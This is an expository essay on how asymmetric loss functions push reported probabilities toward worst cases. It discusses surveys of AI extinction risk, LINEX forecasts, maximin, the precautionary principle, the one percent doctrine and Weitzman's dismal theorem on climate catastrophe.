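The National Weather Service's forecasts of rain were too low by 3 to 5 percentage points on average. Its website never displayed a 0% chance of rain and rarely displayed 10%, so Bickel and colleagues counted a missing figure as zero, which may account for part of the error. An average error in published probabilities can come from software or display rules as well as from the forecaster's view of how bad each kind of error would be.

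### Published estimates of extinction risk from AI

The orchard results give some reason to expect people to overstate the risk of human extinction from AI. Extinction is as severe as an outcome can be, and many of the people who give estimates think governments and companies can still reduce the risk. They may also expect governments and companies to read their estimates, which would give them an audience similar to the farmer who asked for an estimate in the experiment.

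In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or at leading AI conferences. It gave different respondents different versions of a question about human extinction. One version asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, within 100 years. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 14.4%.

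Another version of the question asked about the same outcome caused by humans failing to control advanced AI. The median was 10%, even though this is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome. The difference doubles the odds, a larger effect than poison had on estimates in the orchard scenario.

In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants for the probability of extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, people with excellent records on mostly geopolitical questions. The institute defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000, so its figures are not directly comparable with those of AI Impacts.

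### What the spread of estimates rules out

If everyone applied an outcome weight of a million, anyone with a credence of 0.1% or more would report at least 99.9%. Most answers to these surveys are far lower. In the AI Impacts survey, about half or more of the respondents, depending on the question, gave a probability below 10%.

This rules out extreme weights only if we assume that the respondents' credences are not extremely small. A shared weight doesn't change the ratio between any two people's odds, so widely spread reports could come from credences that are just as widely spread but a million times lower. These are the credences that would produce various reports under three weights:

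| Reported probability | Weight 10 | Weight 100 | Weight 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 0.038% | 0.0038% | 1 in 262 million |
| 3% | 0.31% | 0.031% | 1 in 32 million |
| 5% | 0.52% | 0.053% | 1 in 19 million |
| 50% | 9.1% | 0.99% | 1 in a million |
| 99% | 91% | 50% | 1 in 10,000 |

If the median respondent to AI Impacts had used a weight of a million, they would privately put the chance of disaster within a century at one in 19 million. Very few people who study AI are likely to be that confident that it is safe. If a person's credence is at least 0.1%, their weight is at most about 53 if they report 5%, and about 4 if they report 0.38%. Under the same assumption, a report of 5% with LINEX loss means $a$ is at most about 5.8, which is much too low for reports to crowd together near 100%.

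The test is of little use for interpreting a report of 99%. The person giving it could be nearly certain of extinction, or could have a credence of one in 10,000 and a weight of a million. Such reports are unusual in surveys of researchers but get a lot of public attention.

Everyone else could still be using moderate weights. A weight of 10 turns a credence of 0.5% into a report of 4.8%, which is close to the AI Impacts median. That weight is several times the one implied by the orchard experiments, but participants in those experiments could see the true proportion of bad trees, which limited how far they could stray from it. Nobody can look up the chance of extinction, so concern about underestimating it can affect the answer more.

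Weights may also differ between people. Suppose four people all have a credence of 0.5%:

| Outcome weight | Reported probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 83% |

Two people with the same credence in an AI disaster may report very different probabilities because they disagree about how bad it would be to underestimate the risk. Someone reading their answers would wrongly conclude that they disagree about how likely the disaster is. The gap between superforecasters and AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament could arise this way. If the median superforecaster reported an unweighted credence and the median AI expert applied a weight of about 8, both would have a credence of 0.38%. This is probably not the whole explanation, since people who study AI give many substantive reasons for their different estimates, but we can't rule it out from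 the reported probabilities alone.

### Why nobody can estimate the weight

With enough forecasts and outcomes, economists can estimate how a forecaster weighs different errors. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2002) developed a method for this in *Estimating Loss Function Parameters*. They assume that the forecaster makes the best use of available information, choose a family of loss functions, and find the degree of asymmetry that best explains the errors.

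The method is simplest for piecewise-linear loss. If the forecaster's model is correct, the share of outcomes that fall below the forecast gives the asymmetry of the loss. Suppose a river crests below the forecast in 84 of 100 floods. The forecaster is then acting as if each foot of underprediction is about 5.3 times (84/16) as bad as each foot of overprediction.

Elliott and colleagues applied their method to government budget deficit forecasts by the International Monetary Fund and the OECD. Allowing for asymmetric loss could change whether the forecasts looked rational. With more information about what the forecaster knew, an analyst can also use the method to test whether any degree of asymmetry in the chosen family of loss functions explains the errors.

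We can check rain forecasts against outcomes because it rains often. Bickel and Kim had thousands of outcomes, so they could see that when the forecast was 20%, it rained 5.5% of the time. Human extinction has never happened, and if it did, nobody would be left to analyze the forecasts. As with the levee, even a long record without a disaster would not help much. Suppose someone reports a risk of 5% per century, and we want to know whether their credence is really 5% or 0.5%. If one of those figures is also the true risk, about 65 independent centuries without extinction would favor the lower one by 20 to 1.

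Researchers could instead estimate the forecaster's asymmetry from questions that do resolve, such as when an AI system will pass a particular test. This works only if the asymmetry is the same for questions about extinction. But if concern about consequences raises the estimates, it should raise them much more for extinction than for a test score. In Schmidt and colleagues' analysis, rainfall forecasts had a larger upward bias when the predicted rain was extreme, which is another reason to doubt that a correction from ordinary questions would transfer.

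Asking people to state their loss function might help a little. Researchers could ask respondents for their honest credence and, separately, for the number they would give to a government. The difference would show any exaggeration respondents were aware of, but not a bias like the one in the truck experiment, where people seem to have believed their own guesses.

### Reasons to understate the risk

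Some people may report less than they believe because they don't want to look alarmist, which is equivalent to a weight below 1. Someone with a credence of 10% and a weight of about 0.47 would report 5%, and so would someone with a credence of 0.5% and a weight of about 10. A reader can't tell from the 5% alone whether a person is overstating or understating the risk they believe in.

Forecasters have an unusual reason to understate the probability of human extinction. After an ordinary disaster, the public can blame whoever failed to warn them, as happened to the seismologists in L'Aquila. After extinction, nobody would be left to blame the forecaster, but if the world survives, critics can still accuse the forecaster of raising a false alarm. A forecaster who cared only about avoiding blame afterward would therefore do best to report a probability of zero.

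A forecaster's reputation also depends on how people react to an estimate when it is given. A high estimate may win attention from journalists and lose respect from colleagues, or the reverse, depending on the field. An anonymous survey removes most of these incentives to overstate or understate the probability, but respondents may still care how governments will use the results.

Anxiety may lower the probability that people actually assign to a disaster. In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, LeBreton and colleagues (2022) asked people to identify visual patterns, some of which could lead to an electric shock. They were worse at recognizing the patterns that could lead to a shock, especially when the patterns were ambiguous, and larger rewards for accuracy did not significantly reduce this bias. A mild laboratory shock is very different from human extinction, but if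 thinking about extinction has a similar effect, some people who report their beliefs honestly will give probabilities that are too low.

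## Is the extreme forecast the same as planning for the worst case?

A town can decide to build its levee for the worst flood it can imagine without anyone thinking that flood is likely. But people use a forecast to learn what to expect, so a good reason for an extreme plan may be a bad reason for an extreme forecast. The LINEX forecast does move toward the worst outcome as $a$ grows, and it has an exact mathematical connection to worst-case planning, because every LINEX forecast solves a worst-case problem in which the forecaster doubts their own probabilities.

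### The forecast as a pessimistic average

Call the forecaster's beliefs $P$. A forecaster who worries that $P$ is wrong might consider alternative beliefs $Q$ and use the one with the highest average crest. Without some limit, that would always be the $Q$ that puts all its probability on the worst outcome. So the forecaster charges each $Q$ for how far it departs from $P$, using a measure called relative entropy:

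$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = E_Q\left[\ln\frac{Q(Y)}{P(Y)}\right].$$

This is the average strength of the evidence that one outcome would provide against $P$ if $Q$ were true. It is zero when the two sets of beliefs are the same and positive otherwise. It is infinite if $Q$ gives any probability to an outcome that $P$ rules out.

The LINEX forecast is the highest average that remains after the charge:

$$f^* = \sup_Q\left[E_Q[Y] - \frac{1}{a}D(Q\,\|\,P)\right].$$

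To see why, let $P_a$ be the forecaster's beliefs reweighted by $\exp(aY)$ and rescaled to total 1. Since $\ln(P_a/P) = aY - \ln E[\exp(aY)]$, the bracket equals

$$f^* - \frac{1}{a}D(Q\,\|\,P_a).$$

Relative entropy is never negative, so the bracket can't exceed $f^*$, and it reaches $f^*$ when $Q = P_a$. The deduction for implausibility, $\rho(z)$, in the earlier formula is the smallest relative entropy of any $Q$ with mean $z$.

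Take a levee with a 1% chance of failing and $a = 10$. These are some of the alternative beliefs the forecaster could consider:

| Chance of failure under $Q$ | Relative entropy | Charge at $a = 10$ | Chance minus charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 50% | 1.61 | 0.161 | 0.339 |
| 90% | 3.82 | 0.382 | 0.518 |
| 99.55% | 4.56 | 0.456 | 0.540 |
| 100% | 4.61 | 0.461 | 0.539 |

The best pessimistic belief is 99.55%, and the forecast is $0.9955 - 0.4556 = 0.54$, or 54%, which lies between that belief and the forecaster's credence of 1%.

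Being certain of failure has a relative entropy of $\ln 100$, or 4.61, for any $a$, but the penalty is 4.61 divided by $a$, which is only 0.0046 at $a = 1{,}000$. As $a$ grows, the penalty for departing from one's beliefs shrinks to zero, and the forecast approaches the worst outcome that those beliefs don't completely rule out.

### Robust decision-making

Economists use this formula to model people who don't fully trust their own model of the economy. In *Acknowledging Misspecification in Macroeconomic Theory*, Hansen and Sargent (2001) imagine a game between two players. One chooses a policy, and the other chooses a distorted model to make that policy perform as badly as possible, but incurs a penalty based on relative entropy. The parameter that scales this penalty corresponds to $1/a$. When it is infinite, the second player doesn't distort the model, and the best policy is the ordinary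 one. Lowering it makes the policy more cautious.

Hansen and Sargent tried this on economist Laurence Ball's small model of monetary policy, in which a central bank sets interest rates to keep inflation and output stable. The cautious rules did worse than the ordinary rule if Ball's model was right, and better if it was wrong in the damaging ways they were designed for. Moharrami, Murthy and colleagues (2022), in *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP*, want the same protection for reinforcement learning, where a program may operate in a different environment from the one it learned in.

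Robustness of this kind is meant for moderate distortions. Hansen and Sargent suggest choosing the penalty by asking how easily one could distinguish the distorted model from the original with the available data. For the levee with a 1% chance of failing each year, $a = 1$ leads to a pessimistic belief of 2.7%. If 2.7% were right, it would take about 300 years of records, on average, to favor it over 1% by 20 to 1, so a town could reasonably worry about that error. At $a = 10$ the pessimistic belief is 99.55%. A single year in which the levee held would favor 1% over that belief by about 220 to 1, so the forecaster is guarding against a model that the town's experience has already refuted.

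### Maximin

In the limit, the rule is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example with two options and two scenarios. The first option is worth 7 in one scenario and 6 in the other, and the second is worth 15 and 5. The first option is the maximin choice, because its worst outcome is 6 and the second's is 5. If the second scenario has a 1% chance, this choice gives up a 99% chance of gaining 8 to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1.

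The exponential formula shows how steep the penalty must be before a decision maker who knows the probabilities makes the same choice as maximin. Applied to losses instead of crests, it favors the second option until $a$ reaches about 2.3 and the first option after that. If the second scenario has a probability of one in a million instead of 1%, the switch comes at about 6.9, so making the bad scenario 10,000 times less likely only triples the required $a$.

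Few people defend maximin as a general rule. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended it for special cases in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), building on John Rawls' work on justice. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes them, Gardiner's conditions are:

1. The decision makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
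3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) quotes an illustration from Gardiner. Option A leads to either $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the probabilities should choose B, but someone who knows that A almost always pays $100 and B almost always leads to the slap might choose A.

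Gardiner's decision maker and the LINEX forecaster therefore arrive at the worst case for different reasons. The LINEX forecaster has a usable probability, but the penalty for underprediction is steep enough to outweigh it, while Gardiner's decision maker has no probability reliable enough to use. This matters to readers because the worst-case figure hides a usable probability only in the LINEX case.

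Economists objected to Rawls that maximin makes sense only for people with infinite risk aversion. Infinite risk aversion accurately describes the LINEX limit, but Sunstein, a legal scholar, rejects the objection for cases where nobody can assign probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) partly disagrees with him, arguing that aversion to risk is a better foundation for precaution than aversion to unknown probabilities, and that worst cases can get extra attention without being the only cases considered. On that view, precaution is closer to a LINEX forecast with a moderate $a$ than to the limit.

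The fourth condition also reintroduces probability. Sunstein notes that anyone who can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic can say something about its probability. In the river town, the worst crest is 60 feet if a one-in-a-million dam failure counts as realistic and 46 feet if it doesn't, and maximin provides no way to choose which to plan for.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. Sunstein argues that in real disputes, eliminating the worst case usually costs a great deal. Suppose a new technology could bring net benefits of up to $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million, and nobody knows the probabilities. A regulator following maximin would ban it. Sunstein would first ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and how much the decision maker gives up by avoiding it. This is a rough cost–benefit analysis without probabilities. In an earlier article, *Maximin*,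 Sunstein (2020) called the rule generally a terrible idea for regulation, though attractive under some conditions.

### The precautionary principle

Laws and treaties invoke the precautionary principle, roughly "better safe than sorry", and seldom mention maximin. The principle has many versions. The 1992 Rio Declaration, from a United Nations conference on the environment, says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The 1998 Wingspread statement, by a group of scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity.

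*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) describes four versions of the precautionary principle that the legal scholar Richard Stewart distinguished. Under the mildest, uncertainty should not prevent regulation. Another requires a margin of safety below the level at which harm is known or predicted. The other two apply to activities that might do substantial harm, unless their supporters can show that there is no appreciable risk. One of these requires the best available technology, and the other, the strictest of the four, bans the activities.

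The Rio version of the precautionary principle is compatible with ordinary expected loss, because judging whether a measure is "cost-effective" can include weighing how likely the damage is. In the versions closest to the extreme forecast, probability stops mattering once an outcome is bad enough. Sunstein quotes, for example, a declaration from a European conference on the seas, under which even a small doubt about an activity's safety is enough to stop it if the worst case is sufficiently serious.

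### The argument from ruin

*The Precautionary Principle* (2014), by Nassim Taleb and co-authors, is the best-known mathematical defense of a strong version of that principle. They would apply it only where harm could be irreversible and spread through a whole system, as in human extinction, and would use ordinary cost–benefit analysis for local harms. They call such irreversible loss "ruin", after the gambler who loses everything and can't return to the game.

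Part of their case is that a one-in-10,000 risk of ruin may look acceptable once, but the same reasoning would justify taking it repeatedly. After 10,000 independent exposures, the chance of ruin is 63%, and after 30,000 it is 95%. This is a good argument against judging such risks one at a time, and it doesn't require an extreme loss function. Probability still matters, because a smaller risk takes longer to accumulate. The conclusion that ruin is inevitable also assumes that the risk doesn't shrink too quickly over time. If it halved with every exposure, the total chance of ruin would never exceed two in 10,000.

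Their other argument does make the loss infinite, because ruin lasts forever and they add up its harm over all future time. They assume the benefits of any action are finite, so no benefit can justify any positive probability of ruin. This is the earlier case of one outcome with an infinite loss.

Taleb and co-authors avoid banning everything by treating some risks as having practically zero probability. They reason that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations a day for three billion years. But if the harm is infinite, any probability above zero gives an infinite expected loss, and no record of survival can show that a probability is exactly zero. To set aside negligible risks, they need either a finite loss or a separate rule about which probabilities to ignore.

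The assumption that benefits are finite also fails when an action reduces one risk of ruin but creates another, as with a technology that could stop a deadly pandemic or start one. Avoiding ruin is then an infinite benefit, so expected loss can't rank the options.

### Does precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein's best-known objection is that this happens all the time, even with ordinary dangers. A principle that forbids any step that might cause serious harm forbids both regulation and inaction, because both carry risks. Banning nuclear power may increase the use of coal. Requiring long drug tests protects people from unsafe drugs but delays others that would have saved lives. When the US government considered a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, the head of its environmental agency worried that the cost would close local water systems and drive people to private wells with even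 more arsenic.

Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. People who focus on the risks of a new technology often miss the harm from doing without it.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several replies to Sunstein. One is that he attacks an unusually broad version of the precautionary principle. Most versions apply only to severe threats, and the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. The philosopher Daniel Steel adds that, to be consistent, a version of the principle must not recommend a precaution it would also forbid. If it does, the decision maker has to adjust how much harm or evidence triggers a precaution. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends even the strong version as a rule about who has to investigate, which pushes companies to research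 the dangers of their products. Sunstein accepts the weak versions as sensible.

### Extreme penalties on both sides

LINEX loss lets us test the objection, since it is extreme in only one direction. Suppose instead that the penalty grows exponentially whether the forecast is too low or too high:

$$L = e^{a(Y-f)} + e^{-a(Y-f)}.$$

The expected loss is

$$e^{-af}\,E[e^{aY}] + e^{af}\,E[e^{-aY}].$$

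Setting its derivative to zero gives $e^{2af} = E[e^{aY}]/E[e^{-aY}]$, so the best report is

$$f = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{a}\ln E[e^{aY}] - \frac{1}{a}\ln E[e^{-aY}]\right].$$

The report is the average of two one-sided forecasts, one for a forecaster who fears underprediction and one for a forecaster who fears overprediction. As $a$ grows, these forecasts tend to $M$ and $m$, the highest and lowest values that the beliefs don't rule out, so the report tends to their midpoint, $(M+m)/2$.

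For a yes/no event, the midpoint is one half. When $a$ is large, $E[e^{aY}]$ is close to $p\,e^a$ and $E[e^{-aY}]$ is close to $1-p$, so

$$f \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2a}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The credence $p$ appears only in the second term, which vanishes as $a$ grows:

| Credence $p$ | $a = 1$ | $a = 10$ | $a = 100$ | $a = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.157 | 0.465 | 0.497 |
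| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.270 | 0.477 | 0.498 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.99 | 0.988 | 0.730 | 0.523 | 0.502 |

Adding an extreme penalty for overprediction moves the report away from the worst case, but the report still doesn't show how likely each outcome is. A forecaster who is almost sure the levee will hold and one who is almost sure it will fail both report about 50%. A reader might take that figure for a balanced judgment or an admission of ignorance, when it reflects only the two penalties. In the river town, where the crest could be 40, 46 or, with a chance of one in a million, 60 feet, the report tends to 50 feet.

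The complete paralysis Sunstein describes occurs only if losses are infinite on both sides, because every report then has the same infinite expected loss. If the penalties are finite but very steep, there is always a best report, although readers can learn almost nothing from it about how likely the outcome is.

One possible reply is that the two dangers are seldom equal. Multiplying the penalty for underprediction by a million raises the report by about $6.9/a$, which also shrinks to zero as $a$ grows. Making that penalty steeper has a lasting effect. If its exponent is $k$ times the exponent for overprediction, the report for a yes/no event tends to $k/(k+1)$, which is 75% when $k = 3$. Unequal dangers can therefore push the report toward one side, but its limit depends on the ratio of the exponents and not on $p$.

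The result can differ when beliefs allow no highest or lowest possible value. If the beliefs are normal, the variance terms in the two one-sided forecasts cancel, so the best report is the mean at every $a$. The information disappears when the outcome has both a highest and a lowest possible value, as any yes/no catastrophe does.

A choice between two actions is also less sensitive to extreme losses than a forecast on a continuous scale. If officials should evacuate when the chance of a flood exceeds 1%, that threshold stays the same when the losses from a flood and from an evacuation are both multiplied by a billion. Officials can still use probabilities when the stakes are large on both sides, as long as the stakes are finite and somebody tells them the probability.

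### The one percent doctrine

A well-known case from American politics shows the difference between a worst-case plan and a worst-case forecast. In his 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine*, the journalist Ron Suskind described a briefing two months after the September 11, 2001 attacks, where Vice President Dick Cheney heard that Pakistani scientists might be helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon. In the passage Suskind read aloud for PBS's *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance of this, the government had to treat it as a certainty in its response. *Doctrinal Errors*, an interview with Suskind in The American Prospect, includes a longer version in which Cheney added, "It's not about our analysis".

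On this account, the forecast probability that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda stayed at 1%, and Cheney wanted only the response to be the same as if it were 100%. Suskind objects that the doctrine separated analysis from action and made mere suspicion the standard for using American power.

Some separation between the forecast and the response is harmless. Suppose a response costs 1 and would prevent a loss of $L$. If the chance of the loss is 1%, responding is worthwhile when $L$ is above 100. A nuclear attack could easily do more than 100 times as much harm as an investigation in Pakistan, so acting on a 1% chance could be ordinary decision-making. But someone who treats the threat as certain would respond whenever $L$ is above 1, and would spend more than the expected benefit whenever $L$ is between 1 and 100. Taken literally, the doctrine has the same effect on decisions as reporting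 a 100% chance, even if the analysts still record 1% in their files.

The doctrine would also be impossible to follow for long. A government facing 100 unrelated threats, each with a 1% chance of being real, should expect about one to be real, but the doctrine would have it respond in full to all 100. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), a review of the book, pointed out that the Bush administration didn't react to every such threat as if it were certain. Officials needed the probabilities to choose among the threats, and could still get them because the analysts hadn't rounded every suspicion up to 100%.

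Toxicologists also deliberately keep estimates separate from precautions. To set a safe dose for people, regulators typically take a dose that was acceptable in animal experiments and divide it by 100. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a precautionary default, which regulators should replace when they have better information and shouldn't confuse with a judgment about what the substance does. Anyone who knows the rule can multiply the safe dose by 100 to recover the dose from the animal experiments.

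Other forms of precaution change the beliefs themselves. The philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a "heuristic of fear", giving pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones. Critics reply that discounting the evidence on one side distorts beliefs over time and may do more harm than good. The same problem arises when a hydrologist reports 60 feet because the town ought to prepare for 60 feet. The town may be right to prepare, but an insurer, a bridge engineer and a family deciding whether to move will read the same figure, and each faces different losses.

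## What did the dispute over infinite expected losses from climate change show?

A government with honest forecasts must still decide how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, and an infinite expectation can disrupt that decision too. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that this happens with global warming. Economists usually judge climate policy by averaging well-being over the possible outcomes. Weitzman proved that, under assumptions many of them already made, an average they relied on is infinite, a result he called the "dismal theorem".

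### The dismal theorem

Weitzman's model has two periods, the present and a time about two centuries from now. Let $C$ be future consumption per person after climate damage, in units that make today's consumption 1. Well-being, or utility, is

$$U(C) = \frac{C^{1-\eta}}{1-\eta},$$

where $\eta$ measures risk aversion. He considers 2 a plausible value, which makes utility $-1/C$, so it falls without limit as consumption nears zero. An extra unit of consumption then adds $C^{-\eta}$ to utility. At $\eta = 2$ that is 1 at today's consumption, 100 at a tenth of it and 10,000 at a hundredth.

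How much should people give up today, per unit, for a little extra consumption that is certain to arrive in the future? The price is

$$V = \beta\,E[C^{-\eta}] = \beta\,E[\exp(-\eta Y)], \qquad Y = \ln C,$$

where $\beta$ discounts the future and $Y$ is the growth of consumption. The expectation is the one in the LINEX formula, with $\eta$ in place of $a$ and $-Y$ in place of $Y$. A LINEX forecast of economic decline would therefore break down under the same conditions as this price.

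If $Y$ is normal with known mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the price is $\beta\exp(-\eta\mu + \eta^2 s^2/2)$, which is finite. The trouble starts when nobody knows $s$. People in the model begin with a prior, meaning their beliefs before seeing data, that is proportional to $s^{-k}$. They then update it on $n$ observations of growth. Afterward, their belief in large values of $s$ falls only like $s^{-(n+k)}$, but the price for a given $s$ grows like $\exp(\eta^2s^2/2)$. Here is the competition between the two for $n+k = 20$ and $\eta = 2$, with no average growth and no discounting. For simplicity, the second column applies the large-$s$ rule throughout:

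| $s$ | Belief, relative to $s = 1$ | Price for this $s$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 2 | $9.5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 3,000 | 0.003 |
| 3 | $2.9 \times 10^{-10}$ | $6.6 \times 10^{7}$ | 0.02 |
| 4 | $9.1 \times 10^{-13}$ | $7.9 \times 10^{13}$ | 72 |
| 5 | $1.0 \times 10^{-14}$ | $5.2 \times 10^{21}$ | $5.4 \times 10^{7}$ |

The product grows without limit past $s \approx 2.2$, so the average price is infinite. More data moves the turning point, to about 7.1 when $n+k = 200$, but does not remove it.

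The heavy tail comes from averaging over the unknown $s$, not from a separate assumption. This averaging turns the normal distribution of $Y$ into a Student's $t$ distribution, whose density falls like $|y|^{-(n+k)}$. The theorem also covers other distributions, including ones that would have a lowest possible value if $s$ were known.

The theorem concerns how much people should pay, and even an infinite price doesn't change the probabilities they should report. Weitzman openly gives about a 5% chance that doubling carbon dioxide eventually warms the planet by more than 10°C, and about a 1% chance that it does so by more than 20°C. He bases these figures, which he calls extremely crude, on 22 studies of climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling) and an allowance for gases escaping from thawing soils.

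### A floor under consumption

To get a finite price, Weitzman assumes that consumption cannot fall below some level $D$. He ties it to the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money against small risks of death. Someone who wants $1,000 to accept a one-in-10,000 risk of dying has a value of $10 million. Let $v$ be the corresponding value for civilization, as a multiple of consumption per person. The floor is then

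$$D = [1 + (\eta-1)v]^{-1/(\eta-1)},$$

or $1/(1+v)$ when $\eta = 2$. Estimates for individual lives suggest a $v$ of about 100, which puts the floor near 1% of today's consumption. Civilization is presumably worth more, but nobody knows how much more. At $v = 1{,}000$ the floor is 0.1%. In its final form, the theorem is that the price goes to infinity as $v$ does, however much data people have.

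The floor affects the price because, with a heavy tail, lowering the floor can raise the value of an extra unit of consumption there by more than it reduces the probability of reaching it. Suppose the probability that $Y$ is below $-x$ falls like $x^{-10}$. Lowering the floor from 1% to 0.1% makes consumption 58 times less likely to reach it, but makes an extra unit there 100 times as valuable. Lowering it again to 0.01% makes reaching it only 18 times less likely, and again makes an extra unit 100 times as valuable. If $Y$ were normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the first change would make reaching the floor about 800,000 times less likely, so economists could safely ignore what happens there.

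Weitzman also calculates what share of consumption people would pay to eliminate a catastrophe that has probability $p$. With $\eta = 2$ and a utility of zero at the floor, paying a share $x$ leaves a utility of $1 + v - 1/(1-x)$, and accepting the risk leaves $(1-p)v$. Setting them equal gives

$$\frac{x}{1-x} = pv.$$

| Probability of catastrophe | $v = 100$ | $v = 1{,}000$ | $v = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
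| 0.05% | 5% | 33% | 83% |
| 0.5% | 33% | 83% | 98% |
| 5% | 83% | 98% | 99.8% |

For small probabilities, this is almost the formula for an outcome-weighted probability report, with $v$ in place of $w$, and it has the same ambiguity. Someone who learns only that society should pay 83% can't tell whether the catastrophe is fairly likely or the economist chose a large $v$.

### Nordhaus on how special the conditions are

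William Nordhaus, who developed the widely used DICE model of climate and the economy, argued that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) illustrates this with a building code for earthquakes. If planning for the worst earthquake in 100 years means keeping buildings 100 meters from a fault, and planning for rarer earthquakes barely changes that distance, the code can ignore the rarer ones. A best policy exists unless the distance keeps growing, to 200, 400 and 1,000 meters, as the code covers rarer earthquakes.

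A heavy tail in consumption is not enough to produce the last case. If the probability that consumption falls below a low level $c$ is proportional to $c^\theta$, then $E[C^{-\eta}]$ is finite whenever $\theta$ is greater than $\eta$. With this power law, $\ln C$ has an exponential tail, so $\theta$ is a breakdown value like the one for LINEX forecasts. Weitzman's distribution has a heavy tail in $\ln C$ itself, which is a much stronger condition.

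Nordhaus estimated $\theta$ from economic disasters. In data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, output per person fell by more than half in 1.1% of the overlapping ten-year periods. From these and a second set of disasters, he estimated $\theta$ at between 2.3 and 4.5, all above the usual risk aversion of 2, and concluded that the tail is not heavy enough for the theorem to apply. But the estimates near 2.3 come from the most extreme declines, which matter most here, and their standard errors of 0.4 and 0.75 are too large to rule out 2. A collapsing country can also trade with others and receive aid, which would not be possible if the whole world economy collapsed.

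He also objected that Weitzman had averaged the upper 5% points of the 22 studies' temperature figures, although combining independent studies should reduce uncertainty. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) answered an earlier version of this objection by arguing that the studies are competing models, not repeated measurements of one quantity. He said he would still find the figure disturbing if it were 2% instead of 5%.

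Nordhaus proposed a ceiling on climate sensitivity of about 12°C, based on 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data. That ceiling may well be right, but Weitzman argued that a limit on temperature would not limit harm to a comparable degree. Economists fit their damage formulas to small amounts of warming and extrapolate. If 3°C of warming reduces consumption by 3%, the standard formula, $1/(1+\gamma T^2)$, implies a loss of 58% at 20°C, while the formula Weitzman prefers, $\exp(-\gamma T^2)$, implies 74%. The two formulas give nearly the same losses below 5°C, so experience so far can't show which is better.

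Another objection was that people could see extreme warming coming and change course. Weitzman answered that about 35% of the carbon dioxide people add to the air is still there after 100 years, and 20% after 1,000. Later simulations give Nordhaus some support. Conte and Kelly (2021) describe one in *Understanding the Improbable*. A planner who learns from temperature records starts with larger emissions cuts than a planner with no uncertainty, but within a few decades knows enough to follow nearly the same policy. In another simulation, the planner learns more slowly but can still correct the policy. Both planners understand the climate system except for some uncertain feedbacks, and real governments may not understand it that well.

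The two also disagreed about the burden of proof. Weitzman argued that a policymaker who gives even odds to a heavy-tailed and a thin-tailed model should lean toward the heavy-tailed one, because ignoring it could lead to far larger losses. This is sensible at even odds, but as with LINEX forecasts, the expected loss stays infinite however little weight the heavy-tailed model gets. A policymaker therefore can't use the infinite expectation to judge how seriously to take the model.

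Nordhaus had warned that anyone who accepted the theorem would face a "sea of anxiety" about every conceivable disaster. Weitzman replied that only about half a dozen disasters besides climate change are serious candidates, including pandemics, nuclear proliferation and runaway computer systems, and that each may deserve its own rough analysis. He thought climate change was especially worrying, and in his 2009 article he had estimated that a climate cataclysm within two centuries was about 10,000 times as likely as the impact of a large asteroid.

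### An infinite price for the first unit

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sorts criticisms of the theorem into three groups. Some critics doubt that it matters for cost–benefit analysis, others doubt the heavy tails, and others reject the utility function. Millner rejects the first two groups and accepts the third.

The economists John Horowitz, Andreas Lange and Larry Karp made the first kind of criticism. The infinite price applies only to the first tiny unit of sure future consumption. Once people have set aside an amount $x$ that is certain to arrive, future consumption can't fall below $x$, so another unit is worth at most $x^{-\eta}$. Giving up that unit today loses $(1-x)^{-\eta}$. The loss exceeds the benefit once $x$ is above one half, so people should never set aside more than half of their consumption.

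Millner replies that nobody can store consumption safely through a climate catastrophe. Cutting emissions only changes the odds. Suppose the probability density of warming $T$ falls like $T^{-g}$ at high temperatures and consumption falls like $T^{-\gamma}$. Expected utility is then finite only if

$$g > 1 + \gamma(\eta - 1).$$

DICE uses $\gamma = 2$, and a well-known model of climate sensitivity implies $g = 2$. With these values, expected utility is finite only if $\eta$ is below 1.5, but economists commonly use $\eta = 2$. With a steeper estimate of damage, $\gamma = 6.7$, the limit falls to about 1.15.

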